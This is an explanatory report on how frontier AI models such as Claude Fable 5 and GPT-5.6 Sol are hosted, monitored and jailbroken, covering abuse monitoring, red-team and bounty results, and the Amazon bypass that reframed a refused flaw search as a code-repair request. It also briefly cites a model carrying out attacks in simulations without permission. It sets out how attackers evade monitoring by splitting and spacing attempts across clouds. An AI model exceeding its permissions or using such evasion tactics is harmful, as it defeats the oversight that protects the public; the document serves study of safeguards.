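| | Fable on Bedrock | Fable on Google Cloud (Google managed) | Fable in Foundry (hosted on Azure) | OpenAI models sold by Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who operates the service | AWS | Google | Anthropic, on Microsoft's computers | Microsoft |
| Real-time classifiers | Anthropic's; who runs them is not stated | Anthropic's; who runs them is not stated | Anthropic's | Microsoft's filters; any OpenAI classifiers are not mentioned |
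| Who may read flagged traffic | AWS staff | Google staff; Anthropic's access is unclear | Approved Anthropic reviewers | Microsoft staff |
| What is kept | All traffic, up to 30 days | All traffic, up to 30 days | All traffic, at least 30 days | A sample of suspicious traffic; no period given in the privacy terms |
| Who acts on abuse | AWS | Google | Anthropic; Microsoft's part is not stated | Microsoft |
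| What the developer receives | No prompts or answers | Access to data for abuse monitoring | Traffic directly, plus billing and contact details from Microsoft | No prompts or answers |

The hosts explain in their abuse-monitoring terms how they may question or suspend a customer, but they don't commit to telling the developer about the suspension or about a new jailbreak their reviewers find. They may do so under private contracts. If they don't, a customer whom AWS suspends for attacking Fable 5 could try again through Google, and Anthropic might learn of the technique only if someone else reported it.

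### Privacy and slow attacks

Anthropic hopes that storing traffic will let it catch attacks such as best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt to find one that gets through. The company is also looking for signs of espionage and extortion campaigns.

An attacker might prepare 600 variations of a prompt and send 30 from each of 20 accounts over a month. A classifier that evaluates one conversation at a time and then discards it can't connect the requests, but a system that can search the whole month of traffic may detect that they are nearly identical and link the accounts.

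The attacker can make detection harder by using several clouds. If the attacker splits 600 attempts evenly between Bedrock, Google and Anthropic's own API, AWS holds 200 of them and does not give the prompts to Anthropic. Anthropic may be able to analyse the other 400, depending on what data Google shares with it. AWS's monitoring protects against an attack that stays on Bedrock, but no company would have the complete record of a split attack unless the companies exchanged findings privately.

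Attackers can also make detection harder by spacing out their attempts. Anthropic's policy is to keep traffic for at least 30 days, whereas AWS keeps it for up to 30 days. If attempts were more than a month apart, there would be no earlier request to compare with the latest one unless a safety investigation had preserved the data.

Storing everything creates problems for customers. Banks, law firms and drug companies handle information that only certain people may lawfully see, and some have promised their own clients not to pass data to new vendors. Microsoft was reluctant too, even though it was offering Fable 5 to its cloud customers through Foundry. On 10 June 2026, the day after the model's launch, Reuters reported that Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of it while its lawyers studied the retention rule, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data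 Retention Policy*.

### Exemptions from monitoring

Many business customers have zero data retention, an agreement under which nobody stores their prompts or answers after the model has replied. That option was suspended for Fable 5 on every cloud. On Foundry, Anthropic told customers with such an agreement to open a separate Azure subscription for Fable. A cloud host can't exempt a customer from data retention on its own. AWS leaves the decision for Claude models to Anthropic, and Google Cloud needs the model developer's approval.

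In September 2026 Anthropic announced a compromise in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Customers can keep the stored traffic in their own cloud account, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of that traffic for signs of serious misuse and send any warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate. No Anthropic employee needs to read the conversations. The Stack reports that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy the month before.

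Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from autumn 2026. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use Fable with zero data retention, which AWS offers on Bedrock until 31 December 2026. The real-time classifiers still screen their requests, and Anthropic can withdraw the exemption if someone misuses it. But because these customers' traffic isn't stored, nobody can search it for a slow attack. Anthropic is assuming that such an attack is unlikely to come from a selected group of large companies.

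Sending the warnings to the customer works well when an outsider has broken into its account, because the customer wants to stop the intruder. It works less well when an employee misuses the model, particularly if that employee can influence the investigation. Anthropic also does not explain whether its systems will be able to match patterns across customers' logs, which they would need to do to catch an attacker who uses accounts at several companies.

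Microsoft has a separate exemption for the models it sells itself. Customers who have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme can apply for modified abuse monitoring, under which Microsoft neither stores their prompts nor has people review them. Microsoft may still check requests automatically as they arrive. If those checks indicate severe or repeated abuse, it can restrict access or ask the customer to turn human review back on. Microsoft acknowledges that its detection may be less accurate without human reviewers.

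Google makes a similar concession for one of its own models, the "Cyber Permissive" version of Gemini 4 Argon. Google may log prompts and answers for up to 30 days, but Google Cloud stores the logs inside the customer's environment and by default exempts customers with a master agreement from human review. These customers may be easier to hold accountable than anonymous ones, but the exemption applies to a model whose name suggests it blocks fewer cyber requests.

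### The host's filters and the developer's safeguards

Cloud hosts also offer their own filters, some of which customers can adjust. A children's education company might want to block all violent content, while a publisher of crime novels needs to allow it. AWS distinguishes the safety mechanisms built into a model from those a customer can add around it.

In Foundry, the models that Microsoft sells have filters, called guardrails, that check prompts and answers for harmful content as the model works. Every customer can change how severe the content must be before the guardrails block it, but needs Microsoft's approval to turn them partly or fully off. Only customers who deal with a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme can apply.

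If a customer turns the guardrails off, the model's trained refusals remain because they are in its weights. Microsoft's abuse monitoring also continues, since changing it requires a separate application. But the customer loses a layer that could have caught a request the model wrongly accepted. This could matter a good deal for OpenAI's models on Azure, because they run without any connection to OpenAI's services. Microsoft does not say in its data terms whether it also runs classifiers that OpenAI built.

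Anthropic's classifiers stay on in Fable 5 when a customer turns off the host's optional filter. Customers can't remove the classifiers through the cloud's settings, and they need Anthropic's permission to use a version without them, such as Mythos 5.

Anyone who reports a jailbreak found through a cloud service therefore needs to record which filters were on. If the customer had relaxed the host's guardrails, a harmful answer may show only that the remaining protection was weaker than usual. If the guardrails were on, they may have blocked attempts that the developer's safeguards would have let through, and the same technique could work better on another cloud.

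### Storm-2139 and other stolen access

The best-known case of criminals reselling access to a hosted model involved Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells OpenAI's models. Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit, a team of lawyers and investigators, sued the group, which Microsoft calls Storm-2139, in federal court in Virginia in December 2024. The unit described the case in court filings and in posts in January and February 2025.

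According to Microsoft, members of the group collected customers' credentials exposed on public websites and used them to enter the accounts. They built software that sent requests through these accounts and bypassed the service's guardrails. They then sold access, with instructions for producing forbidden content. Buyers used it to make sexual images of celebrities without their consent, among other things.

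Microsoft cut off the access it had identified and strengthened its safeguards. With the court's permission, it also seized a website central to the operation, which disrupted the service and gave investigators more evidence. Members of the group began to blame one another in online chats, and some posted personal information about Microsoft's lawyers. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it was preparing to refer the case to criminal investigators in the United States and abroad.

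The group needed both stolen credentials and a way past the guardrails. The credentials made the users look like paying customers, so closing an account would have cut off the customer it was stolen from, and the group could have switched to another stolen account. Better refusals would have blocked some of the images but would not have protected the accounts. Because Microsoft ran both the servers and the filters, it could investigate the accounts and repair the guardrails itself. If the same theft happened to a Bedrock customer using Fable 5, AWS would have the stored traffic, but Anthropic would be responsible for the classifiers.

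Credential theft has continued with newer models. In September 2026 Anthropic reported substantial evidence of attempted misuse of AI models over the previous few months, ranging from fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks. It said some of this involved stolen or misappropriated credentials from business customers, but did not name the companies, give a number or say whether any of the credentials gave access to a restricted model such as Mythos 5.

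The owner of a stolen account is often best placed to recognise the theft, since only the owner knows that none of its staff sent the requests. Google Cloud lets Claude customers keep their own 30-day log of prompts and answers to track misuse by their users. On Bedrock, AWS emails questions about suspected abuse to the address on the account and may suspend a customer who does not respond. A company that lets that address lapse could miss the email and lose access because of the thief's actions.

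## How hard is it for a party with access to find a way around the safeguards?

In July 2026 FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation in Berkeley, sent a fixed list of 1,500 attacks to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through the interface that customers use and found no universal jailbreak. Before the model's launch, experts at UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every round of their testing, often within hours. They could watch the safeguards work and adjust their attacks as they went.

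### What each kind of access adds

Anyone with an account can keep trying until they run out of money or the developer closes the account. A bounty programme adds attempts by recruiting many people. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that participants in the public bounty for Fable 5 made about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. A developer can search on an even larger scale. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports more than 700,000 GPU hours of automated searches for universal jailbreaks, equivalent to running one GPU for about 80 years.

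Repeated attempts help an attacker most when the job has many steps. OpenAI argues that serious cyberattacks take dozens to hundreds of exchanges with a model, so the effort grows exponentially for an attacker who needs a separate jailbreak for each one. If each step gets through half the time and a block ends the run, ten steps in a row succeed about once in 1,000 runs. If the attacker can retry a blocked step, the same ten steps take only about 20 attempts in total, which is a minor obstacle. OpenAI's argument therefore depends on its practice of restricting or banning accounts that keep triggering the safeguards. An attacker with a universal jailbreak avoids most of this difficulty, because the same technique works at every step.

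Detailed feedback reduces the number of attempts needed to get around a safeguard. A customer of Fable 5 learns that a safeguard was triggered, but not how close the attempt came to succeeding. Someone guessing a whole number from 1 to 1,000 needs about 500 tries on average if told only that a guess is wrong, but at most ten if told whether it is too high or too low. A tester who can see the classifier's verdicts on each part of a conversation has a similar advantage, although those verdicts don't narrow the search as predictably.

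OpenAI gave this kind of view to four private red-teaming organisations and to UK AISI. They could see the classifiers' labels in real time and read the reasoning of the AI monitor that decides whether to block. OpenAI also gave UK AISI the exact wording of the policy that the safeguards enforce. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that it had also given government researchers models at several stages of development, non-public configurations and classifier data, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

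A cloud host may be able to learn from other people's failed jailbreak attempts as well as its own. AWS staff, for example, can read Fable traffic that a classifier flags. They would not learn about successful attempts this way, because those evade the classifier and are not flagged.

Expert knowledge helps someone looking for a jailbreak choose what to try and recognise a useful answer. Someone who doesn't know how to attack software may mistake convincing but useless output for a working exploit, or overlook a fragment that a professional could finish. Experience with a developer's earlier systems also helps. OpenAI prefers red-teamers who have worked on many of its launches, because they don't have to start from scratch with each new model.

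A less guarded version of the model, such as the Mythos 5 that Glasswing partners use, helps a tester tell whether a poor answer comes from a safeguard or from a limit of the model's ability. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes a comparable option for approved defenders, GPT-5.6 Sol with safeguards tailored to defensive work. UK AISI, a government tester, has gone further and used configurations that are not for sale, running models with the developers' cyber classifiers switched off to measure their full abilities.

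OpenAI used such a comparison to check whether a jailbreak makes the model perform worse. It tested the model on CyberGym, a test of cybersecurity skill, using the best universal jailbreak from its automated search and with blocking turned off. The model solved 83.0% of tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced its ability. With blocking on, the figure was 10.0% before OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

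### Broad classes of weakness

Most known weaknesses fall into four broad classes:

- Ambiguous intent: the same request can be legitimate or harmful depending on who sends it, and the safeguards may guess wrong.
- Split work: an attacker can divide a harmful task into parts that look harmless one at a time.
- Unfamiliar input: safeguards may judge material less accurately when it arrives in a form they rarely met in training.
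- Transfer: a technique that worked on one model may also work on its successor or on a competitor's model.

Developers can reduce transfer by testing each new model against old attacks. 0DIN's *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* gives a rough idea of the progress. The company re-ran its catalogue of known jailbreaks on three Claude models, and 130 worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. These are 0DIN's own counts, and the company promotes its own scanning tool. It regards 11 as a minimum because Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 before the testing finished.

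According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, government testers built an automated system that refined a less effective jailbreak step by step into an effective universal one. A report of a partly successful jailbreak may therefore deserve attention even if the technique currently gains an attacker little.

### FAR.AI's test of four models

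*AI Security Leaderboard* compares Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. FAR.AI collected 67 techniques, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums, and adapted them to work with any request. The techniques can combine into more than 100 million attacks. FAR.AI drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500 by choosing techniques that tend to work in practice.

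The team tried these attacks on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half of the requests were for specific technical information with little legitimate use, and outside specialists reviewed them. The other half were less technical and openly harmful.

Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so FAR.AI tested in three stages. It first tried each attack on eight requests per domain and kept those that worked on at least four. It then tried the remaining attacks on 24 new requests per domain and again kept those that worked on at least half. The last stage used all 72 requests, and an attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 54 of them (three quarters).

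| Model | Random attacks that were universal (of 1,000) | Expert attacks that were universal (of 500) | Total | Cost per find, random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Estimated at over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | Estimated at over $14,200 |

Each count is the number of exact combinations that were universal in at least one domain. Two attacks that differ in one detail count as two jailbreaks, and an attack that is universal in four domains counts as one. The 448 jailbreaks of Grok therefore exploit fewer than 448 separate weaknesses, and one good repair might stop dozens of them. Random search found no universal jailbreak in biology on any of the four models.

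Expertise made a large difference on the two weaker models. About 6% of random combinations were universal on Grok, compared with 77% of the expert's, and about 2% were universal on Gemini, compared with 46%. The two methods succeeded on largely the same models and domains (rank correlation 0.93), so the expert mainly found existing weak points faster. The test was unlikely to show anything else, because the expert chose from the same 67 techniques and could not invent new ones.

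The $58 for Grok is the money spent on random search divided by the number of jailbreaks it found, which explains how *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary for general readers, can give a figure of only $24 for Grok in cybersecurity. The paper separately estimates the cost of getting one reliable jailbreak, since minor variations on a single idea add little and each candidate needs checking. That estimate is $206 for Grok in cybersecurity and $581 for Gemini.

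The $14,200 figure comes from this second kind of estimate and is about 245 times the $58 figure. If both sides use the second method, the median cost across the five domains is $164 for Grok and $393 for Gemini, and the gaps shrink to at least 87 times and 36 times. The ranking stays the same. None of the figures includes the work of building FAR.AI's toolkit, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what an attacker would spend.

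The two strong models blocked requests differently. When FAR.AI sent the harmful requests without a jailbreak, Fable 5's service rejected all of them before the model wrote anything. GPT-5.6 Sol's service rejected 81% to 94% of the cyber requests this way, depending on the set, but only about 3% or less of the chemical requests, and the model itself refused the remaining chemical ones. An attacker who got past Sol's trained refusals on chemistry might therefore meet less resistance from the outer layers, although none of the 1,500 attacks did so reliably.

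FAR.AI reached all four models through their developers' own services, so the results may not hold on Bedrock, Google Cloud or Azure, where other filters may apply. It tested Fable 5 in mid-July, after Anthropic had added the classifier that followed the Amazon finding. The zero for Fable 5 therefore applies to the repaired safeguards and doesn't establish how strong the June version was.

FAR.AI used the same attacks to define its Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets version 1.0 if no known or easily discovered combination of the listed techniques can reliably get it to help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Other developers already use defences against these attacks, so a model that fails lacks protection that its developer could have added. FAR.AI recommends several independent layers, including filters for requests and answers and monitors for the model's reasoning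 and internal activations. It also suggests that governments could require the standard when buying AI systems. That seems a reasonable use for a minimum, provided that buyers don't treat a pass as proof of security, which FAR.AI warns against.

### What a search that finds nothing can prove

If a share p of all possible combinations worked on Fable 5, the chance that 1,000 random draws would all miss them would be (1 − p)^1,000. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.003. FAR.AI's result therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that at most about 3 in 1,000 combinations are universal jailbreaks. In general, n random trials without a success give an upper bound of roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

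The pool contains more than 100 million combinations, so at a rate of three in 1,000, as many as 300,000 of them could work without contradicting the result. If that many did, someone drawing at random would need about 333 tries on average to find one.

The expert's 500 failures don't belong in this calculation because the expert did not choose attempts at random. For the same reason, the 100,000 bounty attempts on Fable 5 do not give a bound of 3 in 100,000. Bounty hunters copy each other and try many versions of a favourite idea, so their attempts may cover only a small part of the possible attempts.

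The $14,200 figure also comes from the rule of three. FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend if working combinations were as common as the test results allow. This estimate therefore depends on the size of the test. If FAR.AI had run twice as many random attacks against the same safeguards and still found nothing, the estimate would have roughly doubled.

The bound also holds only if the scoring would have recognised a universal jailbreak. An AI model did the scoring, and FAR.AI checked it against human judgements of 600 answers. The scorer wrongly counted 2.3% of harmless outcomes as jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of the real ones. If it missed that share of every attack's successes, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and fall short of the threshold. In cybersecurity, the scorer missed only 11.4%, so the same attack would score about 80% and pass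 the threshold. FAR.AI could only measure the miss rate on Grok and Gemini, because the sampled answers from an older Claude and an older GPT model contained no real jailbreaks.

A larger limitation is that none of FAR.AI's attacks adapted to what the model wrote, though some included a scripted follow-up message. *aiXamine* (2026), a benchmark that covers somewhat older models, shows that strong resistance to direct attacks does not always carry over to adaptive ones. Gemini 3 scored 94.9 out of 100 for resistance to one set of direct attacks but only 20 against an adaptive one, and Grok 4.1 fell from 99.1 to 38. Claude-4.5 fell only from 99.5 to 96.

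FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks because each needs its own long search against the live model. Attackers with a single target have less reason to avoid that search. The excluded methods include an automated one, announced by UK AISI in February 2026, that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5, the predecessor of GPT-5.6 Sol. But The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that UK AISI's experts had developed one in six hours, and that it worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI updated the safeguards afterwards, so FAR.AI may have tested a stronger system. UK AISI could not confirm the improvement because of a configuration problem in the version it received.

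FAR.AI's test therefore shows the least an attacker can do. A real attacker can use everything in the public toolkit, and can also adapt, invent techniques and spend months on one model. If the toolkit breaks a model, as it did with Grok and Gemini, such an attacker almost certainly can too. Safeguards that withstand these easy, widely known attacks would keep out many casual attackers but perhaps not a determined expert.

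### UK AISI and GPT-5.6 Sol

The fullest public account of UK AISI's work on GPT-5.6 Sol is in OpenAI's system card. UK AISI's blog has no post about it. The work went in rounds, with UK AISI reporting jailbreaks, OpenAI improving the system, and UK AISI trying again. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in the cyber domain in every round. Some let the model carry out long tasks on its own, such as finding software flaws and developing exploits, and appeared not to reduce its abilities.

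By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks that UK AISI reported, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. This is compatible with FAR.AI's result of zero a few days later, because OpenAI had by then dealt with the techniques it knew about and FAR.AI was trying a list of mostly public ones.

It is hard to know how much of UK AISI's success came from its privileged view of the safeguards. A real attacker could not see the classifier labels or read the monitor's reasoning, and would probably need longer. OpenAI doesn't estimate how much longer. A fair test would give two equally skilled teams the same number of hours, one with this information and the other with only a customer account.

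UK AISI had inside information, so its result is less useful for predicting what a typical criminal will soon manage than for identifying weaknesses. An attacker could find the same weakness later through patience or luck, and a well-funded government might have both. The result also shows the limits of automated searches, since UK AISI still found a weakness despite OpenAI's 700,000 GPU hours of searching.

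### Government and bounty tests of Fable 5

Anthropic reported a better outcome for Fable 5. Before launch, the US government, UK AISI and other organisations spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards, and none found a universal jailbreak (Quartz, 2026). CAISI later tested the safeguards from before and after the June repair, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were extremely strong. Both accounts are Anthropic's summaries of other organisations' tests, and UK AISI's blog has no post on Fable 5's safeguards.

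The absence of a universal jailbreak leaves room for narrower ones. SC Media summarises several outside tests that Anthropic included in its system card:

| Test | Effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | About 100,000 attempts, 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak; two that worked on specific, simpler and more dual-use tasks |
| Private bounty | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| 10a Labs, using Opus 4.8 with Fable 5's safeguards | 20 hours of trying to create ransomware | Unsuccessful |
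| Unnamed partner, testing the launch version | 30 public techniques, single requests for attack planning, exploits or evasion | The model complied with none |

Other outside partners found a handful of successful jailbreaks. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that an independent hacker also claimed, within days of launch, to have jailbroken Fable 5 by prompting, but that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak.

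The published results suggest that Fable 5 was harder to break than GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI repeatedly found universal jailbreaks of Sol but, according to Anthropic, found none for Fable 5 before launch. However, neither company says how many hours UK AISI spent on its model, and UK AISI may have been able to see more of one model's safeguards than the other's. Some of Fable 5's resistance also came from its wide safety margin.

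### Newer models

The best-defended models now take longer to jailbreak. In his talk, Davies described models for which the expert effort needed rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. His team still broke every system it tested. He also found that a model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks. He attributes the improvement in resistance to engineering work on the safeguards.

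FAR.AI's results for successive versions of Grok fit this view. The expert had found ten universal biology jailbreaks in Grok 4.3, while Grok 4.5 resisted all the biology attacks in the test. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 did about as badly as the older model or worse. A customer can't assume that upgrading to a more capable model will bring stronger safeguards.

For Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic reported no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity, which does not rule out less serious ones. UK AISI did not get to test that model before release. eWeek notes that a later review can still uncover problems, but by then the developer can no longer change the safeguards before customers start using the model. UK AISI did test the model behind Fable 5.2 before release.

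UK AISI has also published a post on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model from September. The post covers attacks that the model carried out in simulations without permission, so it doesn't show how hard it is for a user to get past Astra's safeguards. FAR.AI plans to add each major new model to its leaderboard, which will make it easier to compare new models with July's. The comparison will cover only fixed attacks until FAR.AI adds adaptive ones to the standard.

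## What happened when Amazon's researchers got past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June 2026 and took it offline that Friday night. In between, researchers at Amazon got the model to point out flaws in computer code after it had refused to look for them. Amazon's chief executive told the US Treasury secretary about this, and the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using the model. Many details come from people who spoke to reporters anonymously, most of them close to one of the parties.

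### From the release to the shutdown

Anthropic was already on bad terms with the administration. The company had refused contract terms that would let the Pentagon use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, because it wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In March the Defense Department declared the company a supply-chain risk, according to Fortune (2026), and Anthropic challenged the decision in court.

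Officials also worried about who could use the Mythos models. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) relays a Washington Post report that the administration had approved a list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them overseas, and later learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. According to the same report, the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The Amazon finding may therefore have triggered a step that part of the government already wanted.

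A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had informed the government about the planned release several times and heard no objection (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had a scheduled call with White House officials about an unrelated subject. Two people familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that he mentioned the jailbreak and that the officials urged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Bessent was leading the response to Mythos because cyberattacks threaten the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and added that he was concerned about the cyber abilities of all frontier models, including those of other developers. Axios reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, but does not name them.

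The main events of Friday 12 June rest on different kinds of evidence.

| Time (Eastern) | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the day | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull Fable 5 | Unnamed official, to Axios |
| 1 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Unnamed Anthropic source, to Axios |
| 5:21 p.m. | The export-control directive arrives | Anthropic's public statement |
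| About 10 p.m. | Users lose access | Axios and Fortune |

The first two rows are hard to reconcile. Officials describe an ultimatum after long and fruitless talks, while people close to Anthropic say the government set the deadline without first warning that it saw a national security threat. The Decoder links the 90 minutes to the written order instead of the 1 p.m. call. Both sides agree that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke with officials that day and argued that the jailbreak was not serious, but they disagree about how much of that conversation took place before the deadline.

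### How a ban on foreign nationals became a global shutdown

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, which required Anthropic to get government approval before making Fable 5 or Mythos 5 available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national anywhere. Herrera and Nolan, citing a copy that Bloomberg News obtained, report that Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

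Export controls cover knowledge as well as goods. Under the "deemed export" rule, the US government treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even within the United States. If a French engineer at Anthropic's San Francisco office had opened Fable 5 on 13 June, that would have counted as an export.

The directive allowed Anthropic to keep serving Americans, as CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes, but the company had difficulty identifying them. Blocking connections from abroad would have missed foreign nationals living in the United States, and an email address or payment card does not establish nationality. A business customer may have employees from dozens of countries using one account, and may pass the model's answers to its own users.

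The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality as requests arrived, so it shut off both models for everyone, including its own staff. Its other models stayed available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they now need ways to check users' nationality.

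The jailbreak doesn't explain why the directive also covered Mythos 5. Glasswing partners already used that model without the cyber safeguards, so they had nothing to bypass. The government may have included it because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, or because of its separate worries about the partner list.

The legal basis for the order is also in doubt. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, told Herrera and Nolan that Lutnick relied on powers Congress never designed for publicly accessible AI systems, especially when users only exchange messages with a model. Earlier court decisions have treated published computer code as protected speech. These objections would apply even if the Amazon finding had been severe.

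After the shutdown, the British MP Al Carns said UK hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5, according to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026). Several French politicians used the episode to argue that Europe should not depend on technology another government can switch off.

### The return of both models

By Sunday 14 June, senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington to meet officials. The talks ended on Tuesday with the controls still in place. On Thursday, Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal to restore access and develop a shared way of judging when a jailbreak is dangerous, according to Herrera and Nolan.

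On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of vetted US organisations, so the model with fewer safeguards returned before Fable 5. The next day, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that several agencies considered Fable 5 safe to release but that the Pentagon and the NSA had yet to agree. Axios credited Lutnick and Bessent with helping to calm the dispute.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier aimed at the technique Amazon's researchers had used. Anthropic restored access through its own apps and API first and promised to restore it on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry as quickly as possible.

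### What the researchers found

Amazon's report was still private in mid-June. Anthropic had given a copy to Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, and asked for her opinion. Moussouris wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it. Anthropic described the findings in a post on 30 June but did not publish the report with it. The most detailed public descriptions therefore come from Anthropic, whose model was at issue, and from Moussouris, whom it had consulted.

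Moussouris helped write the international standards for disclosing software flaws, set up the Pentagon's first bug bounty, and sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the directive. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she does not say whether Anthropic paid her for the review. She had also campaigned against the controls by the time she published her account, so she was not a neutral observer.

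According to Moussouris, the researchers used open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. They knew what was wrong with each sample, so they could check the model's answers. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to look for security problems, and Fable 5 refused. They then presented the task as an ordinary repair.

This time the model produced patches. Kahn (2026) points out in *'Fix this code'* that a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the patches to find the flaws. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts for testing the patches. Moussouris told the Washington Examiner that the paper discussed no new flaws in real software (*Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, 2026).

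Anthropic adds that in one case Fable 5 produced a proof of concept, which is code that demonstrates how to exploit a flaw. Such code can closely resemble a test for a patch. A programmer tests a patch by giving the software the input that used to cause the failure and confirming that nothing goes wrong. Running the same test on an unpatched copy demonstrates that the flaw is real. A proof of concept may still be far from a usable attack, because an intruder also has to reach the target system and avoid detection.

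Accounts differ on how much of this work the model did itself. Moussouris told the Examiner that people could turn its output into a proof of concept in several stages. People familiar with Amazon's concerns told Axios (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026) that the jailbreak let Fable write proofs of concept. On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic mentioned only the discovery of a few minor, known flaws. It acknowledged the demonstration code 18 days later.

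Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, which produces every answer Fable 5 gives. Some coverage described the researchers as reaching "the underlying Mythos model", which makes the finding sound larger than it was. Its significance depends on which of the model's cyber abilities the technique made available, and the public descriptions show only the repairs and one demonstration.

### Was it a jailbreak?

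Moussouris argues that the technique did not bypass any safeguards. Defenders need a model that can repair faulty code, explain the repair and write a test to confirm that it works, and in her view Fable 5 was doing that. She called the technique "Defense Oriented Prompting", according to The Decoder.

Anthropic's own rules partly support her argument. The company considers repairing known flaws benign and does not intend to block it, but it blocks many requests to search for flaws. Repairing a flaw often involves searching for it, so anyone who knows this can ask for a repair instead. The fault may therefore lie as much in the policy as in the classifiers that enforce it.

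However, Fable 5 refused one request and then gave much the same information in response to another. That meets the ordinary definition of a jailbreak, which doesn't require a dangerous result or bad intentions. Moussouris's argument better supports the view that Anthropic should have allowed the first request than the view that nobody got around the refusal.

Anthropic itself calls the technique a bypass and classes it as a minor jailbreak, one that reaches only requests blocked out of caution. That description fits the search for simple flaws, which other models could also find. It fits the demonstration code less well, because Anthropic lists writing exploits as high-risk dual use, a category it intends to block. Anthropic can reply that this exploit was trivial, but then it is judging the finding by its potential harm rather than by the line its classifiers are meant to enforce.

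### The tests on weaker models

Anthropic's main evidence that the technique did little harm is a comparison with other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the flaws that, according to the report, Fable 5 had found. Anthropic also tested whether eight models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the single demonstration, and all eight did.

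An attacker with access to one of those models would have gained little from this output of Fable 5. That comparison is good evidence about harm, but it has no bearing on whether a safeguard failed. A safeguard can fail even when the output it lets through is harmless, and its developer should want to know whether the same technique works on more dangerous requests.

The test material also limits what the comparison can show. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the flaws as relatively simple and previously known, so some of the models may have encountered them in training. The government was worried about what Fable 5 could do with harder flaws, and a test easy enough for every model to pass doesn't show which model would do best on those.

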